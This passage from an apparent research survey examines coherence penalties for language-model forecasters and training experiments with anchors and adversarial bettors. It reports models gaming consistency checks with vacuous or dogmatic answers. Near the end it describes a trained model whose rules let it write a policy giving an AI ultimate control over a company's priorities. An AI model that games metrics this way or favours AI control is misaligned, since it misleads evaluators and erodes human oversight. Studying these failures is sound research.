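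| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| All ten relations | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

Overall, the logarithmic penalty fell by 15% and the frequentist metric by 4%. The paper's main text reports larger improvements, 44% and 19%, but the results in its appendix support only the smaller figures. Consistency on negation got worse, by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. The training reward scored each question separately, so it never compared an answer with the answer to the question's negation. Most of the training questions were also open-ended, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, whereas the checks use yes-or-no questions.

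The conditional check had the strongest link with accuracy across forecasters, but here scores on it improved by only 15% and 2%. A check that ranks forecasters well may therefore be a poor guide to whether one of them is improving.

In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small model became more accurate but less coherent. He trained it to answer factual questions correctly, with no reward for coherence. Over ten runs, its average accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the average profit a bettor could guarantee on chains of comparisons also rose, from about 0.004 to 0.020. In such a chain, if one thing is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first must be larger than the third. The median profit on negation rose from 0.24 to 0.28, although this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

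### Applying the results where there are no outcomes

Every correlation in this section comes from questions whose answers someone knew. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* hypothesizes that the relationship between coherence and accuracy extends to longer time horizons and more capable forecasters. Researchers can eventually test that hypothesis on forecasts about 2028, but not on questions about free will.

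The explanation from the poker study is a reason for caution about applying its result to philosophy. Thinking more carefully makes people more accurate if their picture of the subject is roughly right. Forecasters can correct their picture when they see outcomes, but philosophers have nothing comparable. Two models could both reason carefully enough to be coherent about free will, yet one could have a credence of 0.9 that it exists and the other 0.1. At least one of them would be badly wrong.

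The dominance theorem still guarantees some improvement on such questions if the claims are true or false, but nothing guarantees that weighting experts by coherence will help. Whether its benefits would extend to philosophers depends on whether coherent philosophers are right more often, and nobody has the correct answers needed to check.

Researchers could at least test whether the relationship carries over between subjects by comparing models' coherence in one with their accuracy in another. If coherence in economics did not predict accuracy in medicine, for example, there would be little reason to expect it to predict accuracy in ethics. If it did, that would be some evidence of a general link, but only for subjects in which people can find out the answers.

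## How vacuous and dogmatic credences escape the penalty

All the penalties described so far are zero for every coherent set of credences, so they can't rank one coherent set above another. For example, two models with coherent but opposite credences about free will both get a penalty of zero.

The credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in the running example could become coherent in any of these ways:

| Credences in A and not-A | Incoherence penalty | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
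|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Only the first pair is sure to improve on the original scores of 0.34 and 0.74. But none of the three dominates another, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which is most accurate.

Coherence can leave most of the substance of a forecast open. On the panel of 14 events about a stock's return, a coherent forecaster chooses the probabilities of three ranges, and the other eleven answers follow by arithmetic. The penalty tests only that arithmetic, not the three chosen probabilities, which contain everything the forecaster knows about the stock. If the claims are logically unrelated, the forecaster can choose every probability freely and the penalty tests nothing. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty as a measurement and a supplement to other training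 signals, not as an objective on its own.

### Answering 0.5 to everything

Vacuous credences carry no information about the subject. The simplest way to produce them is to answer 0.5 to every question. This passes seven of the ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, though the paper mentions only three (negation, paraphrase and expected evidence). The table also shows a slightly more elaborate rule, explained below, that passes all ten.

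| Relation | Every answer 0.5 | Coin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| And–or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 |
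| But | Fails: 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Conditional | Fails: 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Chained conditional | Fails: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

The "but" check catches the constant answer because the check splits "A or B" into two mutually exclusive parts, and the constant answer gives each part the same probability as the whole. The conditional checks catch it because they multiply probabilities, and a product of 0.5s is less than 0.5.

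A program that always answers 0.5 fails three of the ten relations, with logarithmic penalties of about 0.170 for "but", 0.069 for the conditional and 0.185 for the chained conditional, all far above the benchmark's threshold of 0.01. Its average penalty over all ten relations, though, is only about 0.042. By both measures it would have looked more coherent than OpenAI's o1-mini, which failed nearly half of its checks and had an average penalty of 0.06.

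A model that answers 0 to everything passes nine of the ten checks, failing only negation. A model that answers 1 to everything passes eight, failing negation and "but". The logarithmic penalty for these failures is infinite, but a tester who only counted failures would rank the model that always answers 0 as the most coherent of the three. Without the negation check, the test would not detect that model's fault at all, because it is coherent to be certain that several unrelated claims are all false.

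### A fair coin for every claim

The coin rule treats every basic claim as the toss of a separate fair coin. Its credence in a compound claim is the fraction of the combinations of results in which the compound is true. "A and B" is true in one of the four combinations for two coins, so it gets a credence of 0.25. "A and B, or else not C" is true in five of the eight combinations for three coins, so it gets 0.625.

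These numbers come from a single probability distribution, which gives every combination the same weight, so they pass every check that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "given that", however many claims the check involves. A model can follow the rule by recognizing those words, without knowing anything about the claims they connect.

The benchmark's wording makes the coin rule easy to apply. One published example asks whether both of two events will occur before 2028: a US federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, and a nationwide AI policy in Canada. A model could answer 0.25 after reading the word "both". *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* predicts that passing a variety of checks will be difficult without a consistent model of the world. The coin rule passes all ten checks, although its consistent model of the world contains no information about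 the events.

The rule fails when claims are related by meaning in a way their wording doesn't show. For example, it gives each of the four ranges of a stock's return a credence of 0.5, although exactly one of them must occur. A bettor who sells a bet on every range makes 0.25 per unit of total stake.

A model that treats the ranges as mutually exclusive can avoid this loss without any information about stocks. It gives 0.25 to each range, 0.5 to each pair and 0.75 to each group of three. Its penalty is then zero, lower than the average for any of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. Its average Brier score is 0.214 whatever the stock does, while the tested models' scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. At least one tested model, given 60 days of returns, was therefore less accurate than an answer that ignores the returns.

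The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91, but a vacuous forecaster would rank first for coherence and near the bottom for accuracy. As far as anyone knows, the models' developers had not trained them to lower the incoherence penalty, and the correlation might not hold after such training.

### Certainty about one arbitrary world

A dogmatic forecaster is certain that one particular world is the actual one, so she gives credence 1 to every claim that is true in that world and 0 to every other claim. Her credences are coherent because each world is a corner of the coherent set. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, who is coherent whatever events the tester asks about.

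She also escapes the penalty on conditional questions. If her credence in A is 0, her credence in "A and B" is also 0, so she passes the conditional check whatever credence she gives B given A.

Dogmatism is usually much less accurate than hedging. If she is certain that the return will fall in one particular range of the four and it falls in another, 8 of her 14 answers are completely wrong and her average Brier score is 0.571. If she picked the right range, her score is 0, but the penalty is zero in both cases.

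There are as many dogmatic positions as there are worlds, so thirty independent claims allow over a billion such positions, at most one of which is right. Dragonevskiy observes that no purely logical set of bets can exploit a coherent flat-earther. The same is true of someone who is certain of a philosophical theory and accepts everything that follows from it.

### Why training might find these answers

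A model that weighs the evidence separately for each question will give slightly inconsistent answers to related questions, even if it has no systematic bias. If its credences in a claim and its negation are coherent on average, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, its expected Brier penalty is 0.0025. A model that always answers 0.5 avoids this penalty on negation and paraphrase because its answers don't vary.

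A model can also remove variation by rounding to certainty. If it would answer 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 to three wordings of a question, it can make the answers identical by giving 1 each time.

The logarithmic penalty makes hedging more attractive than this, because it charges confident answers more for the same discrepancy. The credences in each of these pairs add up to 1.10:

| Credences in a claim and its negation | Guaranteed profit per unit of total stake | Logarithmic penalty |
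|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 and 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

For a small discrepancy d, the logarithmic penalty is roughly d² / (4p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the claim after the repair. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, the penalty for a given discrepancy is smallest there. A model whose answers vary by the same amount at all levels of confidence can lower its average penalty by moving its answers towards 0.5.

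This incentive to hedge depends on how the variation changes with confidence. The idealized forecaster who runs a simulator of the world n times has an error variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the formula gives her an expected penalty of about 1/(2n) whatever p is, and she gains nothing by hedging. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that language models' repeated answers also vary most for middling probabilities, which weakens their incentive to hedge. They still have some incentive unless their variation shrinks as quickly as hers near 0 and 1.

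If training could adjust each answer directly, the penalty wouldn't push anything towards 0.5. The Brier penalty for credences a and b in a claim and its negation is (a + b − 1)²/2. The fastest way to lower it from 0.7 and 0.5 is to reduce both credences equally, which leads to 0.6 and 0.4. For any set of claims, gradient descent on the squared distance leads straight to the nearest coherent credences, which are more accurate than the original ones in every world.

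But training adjusts a model's internal parameters, and these determine its answers to all questions at once. Consider a toy model with a first impression of each question and one adjustable number s. Its answer is

0.5 + s × (first impression − 0.5).

Suppose training can change only s, the factor by which a model multiplies each first impression's distance from 0.5. If its first impressions of a claim and its negation are 0.7 and 0.5, it answers 0.5 + 0.2s and 0.5, and its Brier penalty is 0.02s². Training on the penalty will therefore reduce s from 1 to 0, at which point the model answers 0.5 to every question. If the claim is true, this worsens the model's total Brier score on the two questions from 0.34 to 0.50. Following the penalty's gradient with respect to the answers themselves would lead from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, but no value of s produces those answers.

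A real network has billions of parameters and may well be able to produce the nearest coherent answers. But many other changes lower the penalty just as much. If the credences start at 0.7 and 0.5, moving them halfway to any coherent pair cuts the guaranteed profit from 0.1 to 0.05, whether that pair is 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. These moves have very different effects on accuracy, which the penalty doesn't measure.

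In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the penalty for incoherence, a coherent guess gets as much reward as a coherent forecast based on evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model trained this way could "Goodhart" consistency, improving on the measure without improving at the task. Dragonevskiy saw some training runs end in constant answers of 0.5 and others in extreme answers unrelated to the truth.

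### Hedging against the worst case

A credence of 0.5 might seem responsible when nobody can find out the answer, and an argument about accuracy supports it in some circumstances. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) summarizes the argument from Pettigrew's earlier work, where he called credences irrational if some alternative is less inaccurate in its worst case. If the measure of inaccuracy meets two conditions, only the uniform distribution, which gives every world the same probability, passes this test. The Principle of Indifference requires the same distribution of someone with no evidence.

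The uniform distribution has the best worst-case Brier score when the score covers every event that can be built from the worlds. By symmetry, its score is the same in every world. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, any other credences score worse on average when all the worlds get equal weight. They therefore score worse in at least one world, which makes their worst case worse. For a claim and its negation, the worst score is 0.50 for credences of 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.72 for 0.6 and 0.4 and 2.00 for 1 and 0.

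The answer depends on which claims one scores. If one scores only A, B and "A and B", the coin rule has a total Brier score of 1.0625 when both A and B are true. Answering 0.5 to all three scores 0.75 in every world, and no other answer has a better worst case. Someone who cares only about the worst case should then have the same credence in "A and B" as in A.

The uniform credence also depends on how one divides up the worlds. With two worlds, one where humans have free will and one where they don't, the uniform credence in free will is 0.5. A philosopher might divide the first world in two, by whether determinism is true. The uniform distribution over the resulting three worlds gives free will a credence of 2/3, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

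Principles of this kind apply to a person's credences before she takes any evidence into account. If she knows that a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails have an expected Brier score of 0.18, while credences of 0.5 in each have an expected score of 0.50. If she still minimized her worst-case score, she would choose 0.5 in each and ignore the known chance.

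In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objects that the uniform credences based on Pettigrew's version of indifference make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose someone is about to observe three swans, each either white or black, and gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. After she sees two white swans, white-white-white and white-white-black remain equally probable, so her credence that the third swan is white is still 0.5. It would be 0.5 after a thousand white swans too, if she had started with equal credences in all the longer sequences.

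She could instead give equal probability to each possible number of white swans, from zero to three. White-white-white then has a probability of 1/4. The three sequences with exactly two white swans share another 1/4 equally, so white-white-black has a probability of 1/12. After two white swans, her credence that the third is white is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. Both ways of assigning credences are coherent and obey Bayes' rule, so neither is penalized, even though only the second lets her learn from the swans she has seen.

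Myrvold argues that if learning should be possible, we should reject the extreme caution behind the worst-case test. He also considers Pettigrew's alternative of weighing the worst case against the best case, and finds that it allows some learning, but not the kind one would expect. In his later book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Pettigrew no longer requires uniform credences but still permits them. He accepts that rationality must allow credences that rule out learning, even if we dislike the consequences.

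The worst-case argument therefore supports hedging by someone who has no relevant evidence, has settled on a list of worlds, and cares most about avoiding the worst score. It doesn't support hedging by a language model that answers 0.5 to a question about free will without considering any of the arguments in its training data.

### Telling uncertainty from emptiness

Someone who has studied the free will debate for years may end up with a credence of 0.5, the same answer as a program that prints 0.5 for everything. No test of this one credence could distinguish them, so one has to look at how their answers change.

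An honestly uncertain person has different credences in different claims, while the constant answer gives every claim the same credence. She may be undecided about free will but nearly certain that no leprechaun has just visited her bedroom, though nobody can check either claim.

Someone who understands a question changes her credence when she considers relevant evidence. A tester could ask how likely free will would be if scientists could predict every human choice a day in advance. Philosophers disagree about how much that should matter, but someone who understands the question would usually expect it to matter somewhat. A model that ignores the condition gives the same credence with or without it, and so passes the expected evidence check. The tester therefore has to check whether the conditional credence differs from the original one.

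A model's credences can vary across questions and shift with evidence without being accurate. A dogmatic model that assigns 1 to every claim true in some randomly chosen world, and 0 to the rest, gives different answers to different questions. A model can also raise its credence in a claim when the evidence should lower it. Testing for variation and shifts can expose vacuous credences, but checking whether the remaining credences are accurate requires claims whose truth values someone knows.

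A forecaster could also report a range instead of a single number. Someone who knows a coin is fair might give heads a range of 0.5 to 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about it might give 0 to 1. Dragonevskiy restates a result by the statistician Peter Walley that ranges are safe from a Dutch book if and only if some coherent credences fit inside them. For example, ranges of 0.6 to 0.8 for free will and 0.4 to 0.6 for its negation are safe because they contain 0.6 and 0.4. Ranges let a forecaster express ignorance, but they also make the penalty easier to escape, since giving every claim a range of 0 to 1 is safe.

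### Confident models with low penalties

Hedging doesn't explain the low penalties that Dragonevskiy measured in small language models. He compared the penalties with a measure of how confident the models' answers were, which he calls informativeness:

informativeness = 1 − H(p)/H(0.5),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the credence p, a standard measure of uncertainty. Informativeness is 0 for a credence of 0.5 and 1 for a credence of 0 or 1. It rises slowly at first: a credence of 0.7 has an informativeness of about 0.12, 0.9 has 0.53 and 0.99 has 0.92.

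Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had seemed almost perfectly coherent within formats, but its informativeness was close to 1 for nearly every type of check. The tenth percentile ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across types. Even for the type with the lowest value, nine in ten of the model's credences were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05.

High informativeness is appropriate for a model that knows the answers, but many of these questions were about invented things, which it couldn't know anything about. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was also close to maximal confidence on almost every type of check. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an informativeness between 0.3 and 0.7, which fits honest uncertainty better. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the larger models' apparent coherence is what he calls confident degeneration. Comparing the models' penalties alone would suggest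 that the larger ones had learned to reason more coherently.

Pooling different checks helped hide the problem. A model that is certain of every claim passes checks on paraphrase, conjunction and chains of comparisons without any knowledge, which lowers the median penalty. But it receives the maximum penalty for being certain of both a claim and its negation. The 7-billion-parameter model's penalties were close to that maximum on comparisons of mountains and rivers.

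SmolLM3, which comes from a different developer, didn't follow this pattern. For every main type of check, its informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher on questions about real things than on questions about invented ones, so it was more confident where it could have knowledge. Dragonevskiy therefore suspects that the pattern comes from how one family of models was trained rather than from model size, though one model from outside that family is little evidence for this.

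## Training with a coherence penalty and what must be added

A model trained only to lower an incoherence penalty can succeed with vacuous or dogmatic credences, so a developer has to combine the penalty with something else. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models on how their answers fit together as well as on each answer separately. One version of their objective adds a consistency score, multiplied by a fixed weight, to whatever the developer already trains for. For credences, it helps to add a third term:

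total loss = task loss + λ × incoherence penalty + μ × anchor

The task loss measures how badly the model performs on its ordinary task, such as answering factual questions. The anchor scores the model's credences in claims whose truth values the developer knows, usually with the Brier score. The weights λ and μ set how much the penalty and the anchor count.

The task loss scores each answer separately. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to humans having free will in one session and 0.5 to the negation in another, no part of the task loss depends on both numbers. The incoherence penalty does, but it doesn't depend on whether humans have free will. The anchor depends on truth values, but only those the developer can supply.

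The penalty and the anchor can achieve more together than separately. Suppose a developer knows that A is true but scores only the model's credence in A. If the model's credences in A and not-A are a and b, the two terms are

λ(a + b − 1)²/2 + μ(a − 1)².

The score for A and the penalty are both zero only if the credence in A is 1 and the credence in not-A is 0, so training favors the right credence in not-A although nobody scored it. For an unrelated claim C, the score for A makes no difference, and the penalty requires only that the credences in C and not-C add up to 1. An anchor can therefore correct the credence in an unscored claim if logic connects that claim to a scored one. It might also correct credences in unrelated claims, if learning to judge scored claims well changes how the model judges others.

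Pres and colleagues warn that a model might become so cautious that it avoids contradiction trivially. They suggest training for consistency either alongside objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or afterwards, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behavior. Such a limit can stop a model from drifting to 0.5 on every question, but it is weaker than an anchor because it keeps the model close to its old credences whether or not they were accurate.

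### Rewarding decisiveness

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic Coherence, Logical Consistency, and Bayesian Learning*, trained language models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated. Andrews cites this self-training among the evidence that training can make a model's probabilities more coherent.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to look for a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to give a probability to a statement and to its negation. If these probabilities are a and b, the probe's loss is

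(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term penalizes incoherence. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which rewards confident answers by penalizing the smaller of the two probabilities.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that arbitrary features can satisfy this loss as well as truth can. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 when the question has the property and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

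The same formula applied to credences about free will gives these results:

| Credences in A and not-A | Incoherence term | Decisiveness term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on this loss pushes the model toward certainty, whichever side it takes. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in A, the expected total Brier score is 0.48 for credences of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.50 for credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.80 for credences of 1 and 0. A fully certain model therefore does worse than one that assigns 0.5 to both. A decisiveness term makes more sense for easy factual questions, where a capable model should be nearly certain.

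An anchor also discourages constant answers of 0.5, but it rewards confidence only if the model is right often enough. Suppose a model moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on a group of claims. If 90% of them are true, its average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. If only 60% are true, the score worsens to 0.33.

### Training against a bettor, without an anchor

Dragonevskiy tested penalties and anchors in training experiments, most of which used one family of models. The experiments come from the same unreviewed, single-author preprint as his measurements of small models.

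He first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in two ways, with four runs of each. The control runs learned only to answer factual questions correctly. The other runs used the same questions but added a penalty, with λ = 1, equal to the profit of the best bettor limited to two claims at a time. The bettor could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats.

The penalty reduced incoherence on new claims, where the median guaranteed profit on negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 in the control runs. But average accuracy was lower than in the control runs: 78.9% versus 86.2% on new facts, and 70.4% versus 95.0% on chained questions, where the model has to combine comparisons given in the prompt.

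The runs behind these averages differed widely. One run with the penalty reached 97.5% on chained questions and 85.5% on facts, about as good as the control. Two others fell to chance on chained questions. Dragonevskiy found two patterns in the collapsed models. In one, every credence was near 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer correlated with the truth.

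The collapse happened even though the task loss rewarded correct answers to factual questions. It did less damage on those questions. The three unsuccessful runs averaged about 77% on facts and 61% on chained questions, so a developer who checked only simple facts could have underestimated the problem.

### Adding the anchor

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score for the bettor's claims whose truth values were known. If a claim was true, he scored its negation as false and its paraphrase as true. He left claims about invented things unscored, because a credence near 0.5 is the honest answer for those. He set μ to 0.5, lowered λ to 0.3, and ran the training ten times.

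He later repeated the ten runs with the anchor but without the penalty. The table gives averages across runs. Each experiment had its own control, and he doesn't report accuracy for the anchor alone.

| Training | Runs | Profit on negation | Profit between formats | Facts correct | Chained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First control | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Penalty without anchor | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
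| Second control | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Anchor without penalty | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| Penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

With both terms, the model became almost coherent on negation without losing accuracy on facts. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion. Of the other two, one scored 84.0% on chained questions instead of the required 85%, and the other got substantially worse.

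The anchor alone reduced the profit on negation by more than half, because it pushes the credences in a true claim and its negation towards 1 and 0, which add up to 1. But it didn't reduce the profit between formats. Adding the penalty did, and also lowered the remaining profit on negation by a factor of about 80.

The experiments don't show as clearly that the anchor prevented the collapse, because Dragonevskiy also changed how he chose the final model. Every 200 training steps, he tested the current version on validation questions, added its error rate on facts to its two average profits, and kept the version with the lowest total. This rule could select a good version from a run that later collapsed. The lower weight on the penalty is a less likely explanation, because four runs with the anchor and the original weight of 1 averaged 95.1% on chained questions. Separating the anchor's effect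 from the selection rule's would require runs with the new selection rule but no anchor.

In the control runs, training on known answers raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83%. The penalty and anchor together added only another 1.6 points, which could be due to chance, since runs within each group typically differed by about 3 points.

### Larger models and other relations

The same penalty and anchor weights were less reliable for a 7-billion-parameter model. The profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% on facts, and another narrowly failed the stability criterion. Dragonevskiy then halved the penalty weight in two runs and raised the anchor weight to 0.8 in two others. All four scored between 76% and 80% on facts. He concludes that one has to adjust the weights for each model size, though two runs per setting are too few to show how often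 runs would still collapse.

Known answers are also useful for tuning the weights. The collapsed run had a profit of zero on negation, so by that measure it looked like a success. A developer with only unresolvable questions could not measure accuracy and might choose the weights that caused the collapse.

Six runs with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, produced a similar result. The mean profit on negation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and five of the runs were stable. The improvement also carried over to negations worded as "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that", the wording used in training. The trained model's median profit was nearly zero with the training wording and 0.005 with the new wording, compared with 0.126 for the control with the new wording. The model had therefore learned something more general than one phrase, though some of the improvement depended on the wording.

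Coherence improved on some, but not all, of the relations that the bettor couldn't exploit. In the ten anchored runs of the smaller Qwen model, the profit on chains of comparisons fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.020 for the control and 0.004 for the untrained model. In the earlier experiment without an anchor, the profit on conjunctions changed by no more than chance could explain. A developer should therefore measure coherence on relations left out of training, as well as accuracy.

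### Letting an adversary choose the checks

A model can learn to pass a fixed list of checks, so Andrews's proposal includes a second model that looks for questions the first will answer incoherently. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version in which a small network had to divide its stake among eight possible bets. Four used real logical relations, and four were decoys, such as a bet that treated one claim as the negation of an unrelated claim. The network's input included the model's credences and clues such as the presence of a negation, but not which relations were real.

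Decoy bets can't guarantee a profit, so the bettor gradually learned to avoid them. The share of its stake on real relations rose from about 50% to 75%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the fixed bettor and got 83.6% of facts right, but its accuracy on chained questions averaged 73.5%, compared with 91.4% before. Training two networks against each other can be unstable, but four runs are too few to show whether that caused the lower accuracy.

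Andrews and Sarkar suggest a different way to avoid a narrow list of checks, by rewarding a model for the coherence of a whole set of forecasts. The linear program calculates this reward exactly. They expect the reward to vary less than one estimated by another model, which could make training more efficient.

Neither method removes the need for an anchor, because even the widest search for bets can't exploit credences that are coherent but vacuous. An adversary could also cause problems in philosophy, where some relations between claims are disputed. In these experiments the adversary can recognize decoys because Dragonevskiy knows which relations hold and settles the bets accordingly. If the adversary proposed that determinism excludes moral responsibility, someone would have to decide whether to allow the bet. If they allowed it, a model with high credence in both determinism and moral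 responsibility would receive a large penalty. An adversary that searches for the largest penalties would tend to select disputed relations like this one, so the developer should restrict it to relations that everyone accepts.

### Consistency rewards for forecasters

The outcomes of past events are an obvious anchor for forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why outcomes alone may be a poor training signal. An event that a good forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 still fails to happen one time in five, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. A model can also earn a reward on a yes-or-no question fairly easily without sound reasoning.

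Lee and colleagues propose auxiliary rewards, which Andrews describes as consistency-based, and subquestions to address the second problem. They argue for training on such signals but report no experiment of their own. Related questions did help in a forecasting tournament for AI systems, where the winner asked its model about alternatives that the original question didn't mention. If the question was whether the first negative GDP growth would come in the fall, the system also asked about summer and winter. This was a change in how the system used its model, not a training reward.

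Two findings give some reason to combine a coherence penalty with a reward based on outcomes. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the outcomes of past events, its coherence violations fell overall but rose on negation. In other experiments, adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. A combined reward could address both problems, but testing whether it produces better forecasts would require comparing it with outcome training alone.

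### When one side of a relation is already accurate

Consistency training can recover the truth about something unscored if the model has already learned a closely related fact. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Self-CTRL* with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads. They trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate sequences of flips from all the coins, and taught it to state the chance of heads for half of them. It learned to imitate the other half but couldn't state their chances accurately. Its answers had a larger squared error than if it had given the average for every coin.

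They then used 40 of the untaught coins for consistency training. The model produced a sequence of flips and separately stated the coin's chance of heads. If the sequence had h heads and t tails and the stated chance was p, the reward was

[h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t).

This is largest when p equals the proportion of heads in the model's own flips. Nobody told the model the true chances during this stage, but its stated chances became much more accurate. R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than always giving the average, rose from −0.40 to 0.60. It was 0.63 for ten coins that the consistency training had not used.

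The flips acted as an anchor because the model had learned them from sequences with the right chances. If it had learned the wrong flips, the same reward would have trained it to state the wrong chances. Pres, Ruis and their co-authors also added a term to keep the flips from changing. If training could freely change both the flips and the stated chances, a model could get the highest possible reward, zero, by making every flip heads and stating that the chance of heads is 1.

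In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues rewarded models when their stated rules for handling sensitive requests matched their behavior. The models often settled on the vague rule "be safe", which is compatible with almost any behavior. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific rules and had judges with conflicting ethical views decide whether a response followed the rule, since such judges tend to disagree about vague rules. When training changed the models' behavior, they also penalized refusals that the rule didn't require.

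Training the stated rules with these additions made them match the model's refusals more closely. Another model used the rules to write requests that the first model should refuse, and the share it refused rose from 36% to 92%. But some rules became consistent by covering a different topic. After training, the model's rule for requests about its identity and human control over AI prohibited things like instructions for hacking credit card systems. The model could then write a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's product priorities without breaking the rule. The judges' consistency score for this case rose from 0 to 1, although the policy was no less objectionable than before.

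### From scored evidence to an unscored claim

Few philosophical theses have a relation to known facts as direct as that between a coin and its flips. They can still have a looser connection through evidence. Suppose nobody can find out whether A is true, but an event E will resolve, and a model states these credences:

- 0.8 in E if A is true
- 0.3 in E if A is false
- 0.4 in E.

By the law of total probability, its credence x in A must satisfy

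0.4 = 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.2. If the model says 0.7, it is incoherent, because its credence in E should then be 0.65. This is the expected evidence relation from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* with the claim and the evidence exchanged.

An anchor can now affect the credence in A. Suppose scoring the model on many events like E teaches it to give E a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.4. If its two conditional credences stay the same, it must raise its credence in A from 0.2 to 0.6.

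However, the model can also change its conditional credences, and nobody can score those. When E resolves, the outcome bears on the credence in E given whichever of A and not-A is true, but nobody knows which one is true. A model can keep a credence of 0.9 in A by giving E a credence of 0.41 if A is true and 0.31 if A is false. These numbers also produce 0.4 for E, so the model passes the check and gets the same score when E resolves.

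For fixed conditional credences, the credence in A is

(c(E) − c(E given not-A)) / (c(E given A) − c(E given not-A)).

The denominator measures how much A matters to E. When it is small, a tiny change in the credence in E allows a large change in the credence in A. In this table the credence in E is 0.4, and the last column shows what happens if it could be wrong by up to 0.02:

| E if A is true | E if A is false | Required credence in A | Range if E may be wrong by 0.02 |
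|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Any | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, the model treats E as irrelevant to A. Its credence in E is 0.4 whether or not A is true, so any credence in A is coherent. Training on E would therefore not change the model's credence in A through this relation.

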